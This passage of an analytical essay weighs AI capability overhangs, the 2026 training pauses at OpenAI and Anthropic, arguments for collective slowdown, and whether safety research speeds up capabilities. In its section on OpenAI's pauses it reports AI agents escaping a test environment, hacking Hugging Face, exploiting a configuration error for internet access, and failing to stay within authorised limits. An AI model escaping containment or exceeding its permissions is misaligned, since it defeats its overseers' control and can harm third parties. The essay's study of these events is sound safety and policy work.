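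The calculation makes acceleration look better than it should in one respect, because it assumes that developers can't increase g. ChatGPT attracted money and engineers that might otherwise have come later. The more a training run brings such inputs forward, the less of the lost time is recovered later. Christiano's figure of one half already includes a guess about this effect. Fast-growing chip production supports his second premise, but only to the extent that chip makers would have expanded anyway.

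### Evidence and alternative histories

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, described an attempt to test the argument with data. A large advance should tend to be followed by slower progress while the trend catches up if progress follows an underlying trend, but not if advances arrive at random and build on each other. In data on AI and other technologies, the group found no sign that a large advance changed the later percentage rate of progress.

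That is weak evidence against Christiano's third premise. The work was unpublished, used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, and mostly covered technologies whose progress was close to exponential. It could easily have missed a slowdown as a technology approaches its limits. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right.

Conjecture instead disputed Christiano's assumption that others would have found the easy gains sooner or later. It argued that the current approach, in which developers scale up one large general model, was a historical accident. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have worked with symbolic systems, or with many small LSTMs that each handle part of a problem. Conjecture thought several of these approaches would have been safer. If nobody would have exploited the overhang, using it up early did not slow later progress.

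GPT-3's history gives this objection limited support, since even DeepMind's early start on scaling came after Irving moved from OpenAI. Researchers would probably have noticed the transformer's advantage over the LSTM anyway, but they might have taken years longer to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on larger models. The objection hardly matters for recent training runs, since Conjecture itself thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had settled the field's direction.

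Christiano expected the effect to vary with the kind of progress. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, is an obvious idea that needs no new factories or long preparation. Delaying it gains little, because others will soon think of it and catch up.

Another participant described the ideal conditions for closing an overhang. Suppose everyone knows that AGI is X years away, and pressing a button instantly completes half of the remaining research, followed by a halt until the field is back on its old schedule. Pressing it doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner, and it gives safety researchers better systems to study. But if the overhang is the only remaining barrier to AGI, closing it brings AGI immediately. Real training runs lie somewhere between these cases, and no halt is guaranteed to follow them.

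### Pauses and unused techniques

In Gan's model, a pause creates a compute overhang because chips keep accumulating while research stops. His capability equations imply the following figures, which he doesn't report, for a 12-month pause by every developer, after which they return to a 50% research share.

| When the pause begins | Delay in the end date | Time from restart to the end, compared with no pause |
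|---|---|---|
| At the start of the takeoff period | 5.2 months | 11.2 months instead of 18 |
| After 15 months, about halfway in capability | 10.6 months | 1.6 months instead of 3 |

An early pause loses more than half of the time it gained. A late pause keeps most of it, but the second half of development then takes only about half as long. The second row therefore supports both people who worry about sudden jumps and people who want more time to prepare. Which effect matters more depends on whether the safety work done during the pause still applies to models built afterward.

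In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. If Christiano's fourth premise is right and research on nearly dangerous models is far more useful, months gained late are worth more than they are in Gan's model. Pausing chip production as well as research would also create less overhang, since Gan's result depends on compute doubling every six months throughout. Investors might not keep paying for chips that developers had agreed to leave idle.

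Unused techniques can create an overhang even when no chips are idle. A trained model can often do more than its users get from it, and better prompts, tools or further training draw out the rest. The reasoning models that followed o1 suggest that this unused capability can be large. In a 2025 debate, one participant guessed that it had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already achieved the easier gains. He thought that running a model with much more compute might still preview the capabilities expected 6 to 12 months later, at a high price.

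Others in that debate expected more untapped capability in tasks such as managing a business or using a web browser, where developers had invested far less effort than in programming. On one set of programming tasks, a model scored 67% with only a basic tool and 74% with a more elaborate set-up. This implies a modest amount of untapped capability in programming but doesn't establish how much there is in other work. Where there is a lot, a developer that stops training bigger models can still speed up the field by getting more out of its existing ones.

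## What happened when developers held back

If a leading developer's training runs speed up the rest of the field, the rest should slow down when that developer holds back. The predicted slowdown can be small. In Gan's model of three racing developers, the field loses only about two months when one almost stops. The late publication of the GPT-3 and Gopher papers is a poor test, because OpenAI and DeepMind kept doing research while they waited to publish. Cases in which a developer withheld a finished model or stopped training one are better evidence, and most of them date from 2026.

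### Models that stayed small or private

EleutherAI stopped scaling up its language models at 20 billion parameters in early 2022. By one participant's account, it did so partly to avoid speeding up progress, but it also couldn't get enough chips, so it's unclear how much of the decision was restraint. Meta published the much larger OPT-175B a few months later, and the BLOOM collaboration released an open-weight model of similar size that summer.

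Anthropic had an early version of Claude working by mid-2022 but didn't release Claude until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's decision didn't prevent the investment boom, but it may have delayed it. If a free Claude would have caused the same excitement in July 2022, keeping it private delayed the boom by about four months. That is a generous assumption, because few people had heard of Anthropic, and even OpenAI's staff didn't expect a chatbot to become so popular.

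In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By Amodei's account, then, rivals caught up somewhat without a public Mythos, which suggests that they didn't depend much on it. But Anthropic announced the model in April, so for the last two months rivals knew what it could do, and they could still learn from the Claude models already on sale. Amodei also has an interest in making the sacrifice look large.

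### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs relied on and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The company disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

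A second restriction came on 7 August, when OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Next Web reports that over the following week, the company's compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

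The restriction moved compute to other work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Experiments on weaker models can still produce knowledge for the next large run, and most of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 went to things other than final training runs. A company can therefore pause its biggest run and lose much less progress than the length of the pause suggests. However, the compute figures don't show how useful the other work was. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring also uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it covers, and this continues after training resumes.

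OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 20 September it paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart only on 23 October.

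*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company had released Astra 6.2 and a smaller companion model, Sol 6.2, by 26 November. Customers therefore got an improved Astra less than two months after the planned release.

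OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). But the field as a whole may not have slowed down, because any customers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would have given Anthropic more money for its next model, even as OpenAI lost revenue.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

The day after OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By the end of August, Anthropic had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

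Anthropic then postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced this on 30 November in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the delay.

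Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case, the delay would have been an ordinary gap between large runs. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its IPO prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The postponement was therefore probably real, though its effect on Anthropic's progress is unknown.

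### What rivals released in the meantime

| Restraint | Releases by rivals during it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run on hold, until 28 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay, from November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November), OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (by 26 November) |

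Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the date for Gemini 4 Neon and counts four new Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month it had planned to begin pre-training their successor.

Rivals had made the important decisions about the models on this list long before the pauses, so the list doesn't show that they ignored the pauses. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If the usual gap is still anywhere near that long, the models released in November 2026 finished pre-training in the spring, before any of the OpenAI and Anthropic training pauses. If a rival changed its training plans because of Anthropic's delay, the effect would appear in the models it releases in 2027.

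Even then, the effect would be hard to detect. A rival that copies Anthropic's advances would eventually fall six weeks behind schedule too, but measured lags already vary by months between tests. An 11-day pause would be even harder to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, and Anthropic introduced stronger defences against distillation that autumn. If Chinese developers fall behind in 2027, the pauses, the defences or both could explain it. A more informative test would need one leader to stop training for much longer than the usual gap between competitors, while outsiders recorded when its rivals started and changed their own runs.

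### Acting alone or together

Developers increasingly say that they should slow down, but they have promised little that doesn't depend on what others do. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened the pledge, so that it no longer has to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue (The Next Web, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). OpenAI has a similar exception, a 2025 clause that allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

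Neither policy predicts behaviour very well, since Anthropic delayed a major run nine months after weakening its promise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a simple version of the reasoning behind this approach. If you think things have an 80% chance of going well when you build powerful AI quickly, but a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. Asking everyone to slow down together would still make sense. The argument depends on a company believing it is safer than its rivals, and any of them could believe that.

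In late July 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop on their own.

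Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind", writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards, which he wants auditors or governments to enforce.

Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" six days later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

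1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, which lets others see what it does but doesn't slow it down. The second step needs an exemption from US antitrust law, because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by early December neither company was giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.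 Outside evaluators could eventually confirm whether a pause is real, but only if they can see the training schedule.

In the essay's second part, Amodei added a restriction that Anthropic has adopted alone: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule slows this process within the company, but it doesn't stop competitors from learning from the model once it is on sale.

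These measures are short compared with what Amodei thinks is needed. He wrote in September that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. A six-week delay is 6–12% of that. He still calls it very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He apparently thinks each company can decide when a model needs more work. That could be enough for a flaw that mainly harms the company's own customers, but it works less well for a capabilities externality, which a company has little commercial reason to consider.

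The US administration objects to a slowdown mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

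Bessent's argument is strongest if Chinese developers make progress on their own. If they do, a six-week pause by every US company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the US lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers mostly copy American advances, they could catch up with existing models during a pause but would struggle to pull ahead with nothing new to copy. If they copy as much as Anthropic says, the case against an American pause is weaker. But a government that overestimates the copying could lose its lead.

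Amodei wants to reduce that risk with limits on chip exports, better protection for model weights, and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The article cites a formal model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the country that is behind sometimes sprints while the leader pauses. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it loses access to chips. On that view, sharing evidence of danger with China would do more for a joint slowdown than export controls, although some of that evidence might also help Chinese developers build stronger models.

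### Carlsmith on capability restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives one of the fullest accounts of when slowing down makes sense. He argues that if making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than a race allows, people either slow down or accept catastrophe. Using AI to do the safety research helps, but that also takes time.

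A developer acting alone can either "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or drop out of the race and let others pass. Anthropic's six-week delay is closest to burning a lead. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, burning a lead gives a developer only a few months. One that drops out can stay out for as long as it likes and share its safety research, but the remaining developers still pose the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks that serious restraint has to be collective, and he considers national regulation much more achievable than an international agreement.

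He also disputes the common view that rivals always do better by racing. In his example, there is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. If a joint slowdown leads to a future worth halfway between 1 and v, the expected values are as follows.

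| | You rush and get there first | You hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Rival rushes | 0.5 | 0.4v |
| Rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.45(1 + v) |

When the rival rushes, you should rush too, unless you prefer the rival's future to your own by a wide margin. When the rival holds back, you should also hold back as long as

$$0.45(1 + v) > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad v > 0.11$$

A country should join a slowdown unless it thinks a future led by its rival would be worth less than about a ninth as much as one it led itself. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests he places very little value on a future led by China, and a country with that view does better to rush whatever its rival does. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning also fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush regardless.

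Even a perfectly coordinated delay postpones the benefits of safe AI, and Carlsmith estimates how much it would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. If superintelligence would remove both dangers, each extra year of delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least a few years. By the same reasoning, waiting for near-certainty would be a mistake once further research is barely reducing the risk.

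Carlsmith worries most about how restraint might work in practice. An international body strong enough to stop dangerous projects everywhere could concentrate power in very few hands, and a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage. A pause could also create an overhang or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still wants governments to build the means to slow AI down before they know whether they will need them, because they may have little time to build them once the evidence of danger is clear.

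## Should safety researchers hold back?

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with companies and governments, but individual safety researchers face smaller decisions of the same kind, such as whether to work on a safety technique that also makes models more useful, publish what they know about the abilities of current models, or help train a larger model so they can study its dangers. These activities speed up the field by very different amounts, so a person can consistently defend one and refuse to take part in another.

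### A rule or a trade-off

In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks debated online whether safety researchers should avoid work that improves models as a by-product. Christiano thought avoiding it would be a mistake, because researchers would give up realistic approaches in exchange for small delays. Hendrycks replied that researchers had plenty of other work, such as making models resist inputs designed to fool them, searching for hidden backdoors, and studying how models work internally. He thought most of this work left general capabilities unchanged.

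Hendrycks wanted researchers to aim for minimal capabilities externalities rather than choose projects by estimating their ratio of safety to capabilities. He agreed that, in principle, the best research has the best ratio. But the estimates are uncertain, companies are competing to build more capable models, and people easily convince themselves that the work they want to do is beneficial.

Christiano objected to the ratio itself. A project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinite ratio, so it beats one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Christiano preferred the larger project, counting as one unit whatever takes a similar amount of work to find. His alternative was to subtract:

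$$\text{score} = S - XK$$

where S is the safety gained, K the capabilities gained, and X the harm from a unit of capabilities relative to the good from a unit of safety. The larger project scores 10 − X and the smaller one scores 1, so the larger one is better as long as X is below 9.

Christiano didn't give a value for X, but he offered relevant numbers in another 2023 debate, in the comments under Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. He guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does about 10 times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. But if a tenth of AI researchers work on safety, a month of capabilities progress also takes about 10 times as much work as a month of safety progress. The two factors cancel, so X is about 1 and the larger project comes out ahead by 9 to 1. For the smaller project to come out ahead, speeding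 up capabilities by a month would have to do more than 90 times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Someone who thinks current safety research is nearly worthless might accept that figure, but would also doubt that the larger project produces 10 units of safety.

Subtracting capabilities from safety works only if researchers estimate both honestly. Suppose a project produces 10 units of safety and 20 of capabilities, but the researcher proposing it counts only 4 of the 20. If X is 1, the project's real score is −10, but the researcher calculates +6. Hendrycks's rule would stop both this project and the one Christiano preferred. Which approach does better depends on how common each kind of project is and how badly people misjudge their own work.

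Conjecture thinks the misjudgement is serious. Investors, conferences and the press reward capabilities much more than alignment, so Conjecture wants arguments for advancing capabilities to meet a far higher standard of proof, much as people demand overwhelming reasons before they accept a theft. Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that he had seen different pressures, including discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity and colleagues' approval of safety work. Both sides relied only on personal experience.

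### How much safety research speeds up the field

Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much of the progress depends on compute. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument and gave no data.

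The two guesses can at least be checked against each other. If the pace of progress grows with the number of researchers raised to a power e, then the 3% guess means that

$$1.1^{e} = 1.03, \quad \text{so} \quad e \approx 0.31$$

Let B be the contribution of an average safety researcher to capabilities, as a fraction of what someone working directly on capabilities contributes. When a tenth of the field works on safety, their by-products multiply the pace by

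$$\left(\frac{0.9 + 0.1B}{0.9}\right)^{0.31}$$

Christiano guessed that B is about 10%. He thought others in the safety community assumed something like 100%, and often ten times that for good alignment work.

| Value of B | Increase in pace | Time saved on a ten-year path | Harm as a share of the good from safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 12 days | 10% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 4 months | 100% |
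| 1,000% | 26% | 2 years | 1,000% |

The increase stays under 1% as long as B is below about 29%, so Christiano's guesses are consistent. The last column multiplies three of his quantities: the safety share of the field (10%), B, and the tenfold harm of a month's acceleration. If only 1% of researchers work on safety, the harm is a tenth as large. Christiano put the harm at about 1% of the value of safety work, since cheaper chips, trained engineers and experience with products also bring powerful AI closer. He thought that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would lose at least two to four times as much value as doing 30% less of everything.

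Conjecture warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. The table already includes that total, because it covers the by-products of the whole safety field. The disagreement is about B, which nobody in either debate had measured.

A few safety researchers can also have much larger effects than the average. If one in a hundred contributes ten times as much to capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher, and the rest contribute nothing, B is still only 10%. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top 10. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. That is far more than a tenth of an ordinary capabilities researcher's contribution, although his guess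 covers early language model training as well as RLHF.

In that case a rule for everyone would burden 99 people to restrain one. It would make more sense to look closely at the rare projects that could change how the whole field trains or sells its models, if anyone can spot them in advance. RLHF was hard to spot. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

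### RLHF and the meaning of "capabilities"

Hendrycks cited RLHF as an example of how much damage a safety team could do. OpenAI's alignment team had used it to build InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and he thought ChatGPT would have arrived far later without this work. He also blamed the work for Google's response and for billions of dollars of new investment. Christiano again blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, and pointed out that Anthropic had used a very similar assistant for research without attracting attention. He wanted people to object when a company deliberately stirs up excitement, not when its safety research makes its products work better.

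The two also meant different things by "capabilities". Christiano pointed out that companies hesitate to use models that fail unpredictably or state falsehoods with confidence. Research that fixes these problems makes AI more valuable and attracts investment, even if the model is no better at reasoning. Hendrycks counted only general abilities, such as reasoning, planning, efficient learning and following clear instructions. By this definition, training an image classifier to resist adversarial inputs has no capabilities externality, since it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. He granted that safer products sell better but considered the effect small. He argued that if researchers had to avoid everything that might attract investment, they couldn't even discuss the dangers of AI in public.

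Hendrycks's definition is useful because researchers can measure whether work meets it. But the harm he attributes to InstructGPT reached the field through investors and a frightened competitor, and benchmarks don't measure those effects. His rule would have classified InstructGPT as capabilities work, but it wouldn't have shown that InstructGPT mattered more than any other improvement in following instructions.

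Any acceleration from RLHF has to be weighed against what it did for safety. Christiano worked on it because more ambitious alignment methods need the same machinery. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge evaluate an answer that the human couldn't check alone, and the developer then trains on the judge's verdicts. He also thought researchers would learn more about the failures of RLHF by building it than by speculating, and that a community that avoided all useful engineering would be bad at putting its own ideas into practice. He conceded that most of these benefits disappear if this approach to alignment can't work. People who believe it can't will think RLHF sped up the field with little benefit to safety, however large or small they think the speedup was.

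### Measuring the overlap between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks later helped to test how far safety benchmarks really measure something separate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word for presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescale the tests so that they have the same average and spread.
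2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounts for about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their result on a safety test, then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

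$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues do the same with training compute in place of the capabilities score. In this selection of their results, a higher score on a test always means a safer model.

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
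|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% | 92% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% | 83% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% | 80% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% | 34% |
| Resistance to automated jailbreaks | GCG | −28% | −9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −67% | −67% |
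| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% | −91% |

Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four tests in the table track general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues find this overlap in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A developer can raise its score on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model. That model is also likely to flatter its users more and contain more knowledge about weapons, so better scores on some safety tests don't mean it is safer overall.

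The choice of metric can decide the result. Two common measures of calibration are the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, and the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

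where c is the stated confidence and p_c the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Calibration determines the first part, while the other shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Three invented models show what this does to a comparison. Lower is better on both measures.

| Right answers | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
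| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The overconfident model has the best Brier score because it is the most accurate. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues find that accuracy has a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with the RMS calibration error. A team that wants to improve calibration without improving capabilities should therefore report the RMS calibration error.

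These correlations show that more capable models do better on a safety test, but they don't directly measure capabilities externalities. Hendrycks and Christiano disagree about whether safety work makes models more capable. To measure that, a researcher has to apply a safety technique to a fixed model and test its capabilities before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. A low correlation also doesn't rule out a commercial effect, because businesses may well buy more of a model that resists jailbreaks.

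The weaker correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value between about −8% and 64%, by a standard approximation. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble one another. This doesn't undermine the results for tests like QuALITY, but Discrim-Eval could easily fall on the other side of the 40% threshold that Ren and colleagues use to define a low correlation.

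Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. They also advise researchers to leave problems that bigger models will solve anyway and work on those that persist or get worse. This advice saves effort whether or not acceleration is harmful. Christiano thought many complaints about externalities were really complaints that the work didn't improve safety, which would make it a waste even if it accelerated nothing. Much of *Safetywashing* makes that complaint. It particularly criticizes research on human preferences and on supervising superhuman AI, areas Christiano helped to develop.

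### Publishing what models can do

Publishing the results of a capability test may help developers decide what to work on and investors decide what to fund, even though the test doesn't make any model more capable. In mid-2023, Christiano argued for publishing anyway. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a group he had helped start, which tested whether language models could do dangerous things on their own. He wanted such groups to share their test tasks, results, and frank descriptions of what models do well and badly. He was even willing to share small improvements in the design of the tested systems when those were hard to separate from the results.

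He expected the benefits to come through better decisions. A company that underestimates its model won't spend enough to protect it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react mostly to what AI can demonstrably do. He guessed that realistic improvements in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

The harms seemed smaller to him because the people pushing hardest for progress already know the models well, so published results mainly inform outsiders. Shortages of chips and trained engineers also limit how much extra enthusiasm can speed up progress. And faster progress now reduces overhang, the room for rapid catch-up later, so part of any time lost is regained. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harms.

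Part of Christiano's case concerned language model agents, programs that use a model repeatedly to plan a task and carry it out step by step. He thought that speeding these up might even be good for safety, because people can read the intermediate steps and an agent built from understandable parts can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model inside it. That argument is now weaker in one respect. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, so parts designed by people provide less assurance, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. On the other hand, outsiders who had seen good tests of such agents would have been less surprised.

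Before paying for more tests, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked other researchers whether safety researchers should hold back. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) then invited applications to build benchmarks for language model agents and to study how language models affect the real world. Cotra thought that speeding up AI was harmful, other things being equal, but that the benefits of better measurement outweighed the harm.

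She worried about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can act alone. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one pays for it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

To guard against this, Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports that 30 replied and 25 of those were on the positive side. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still be a narrow majority. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't unusually optimistic for her field, but weaker evidence that she was right, since the respondents had no measurements of acceleration either and may have shared the same blind spots.

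Benchmarks can speed up the work they measure. Ren and colleagues point out that developers compete on benchmarks as well as using them to diagnose what models can do. A demanding public test of agents gives every company a target and a way to check which training methods work. Keeping the test private removes much of that benefit to developers, though outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. Open Philanthropy's funding calls also excluded projects to build more capable agents. It later asked for harder tests because models were close to the maximum score on some existing ones.

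Another critic doubted that anyone would use the knowledge well. He thought there was no workable plan for responding when tests show dangerous capabilities, so researchers should push for hard limits immediately. The pauses of 2026 partly counter his doubt, because early evidence about Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to take stricter precautions, though it still released the model within a month.

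Conjecture cited chain-of-thought prompting as an example of how silence might slow the field. It said that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, knew about the technique well before it became widely known. After it did, companies began training models to write out their reasoning, and Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress drastically. Christiano thought the delay had made almost no difference. People had discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it even earlier. He thought it spread late because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well.

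Later events support Christiano and Conjecture on different points. Christiano asked in 2023 what significant gain had come from training models to reason step by step, and o1, released the following year, was one. Conjecture was right that the idea would matter a great deal. But o1 appeared more than two years after chain-of-thought prompting had become widely known, so for most of that time the field evidently lacked something other than the idea.

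### Training larger models in order to study them

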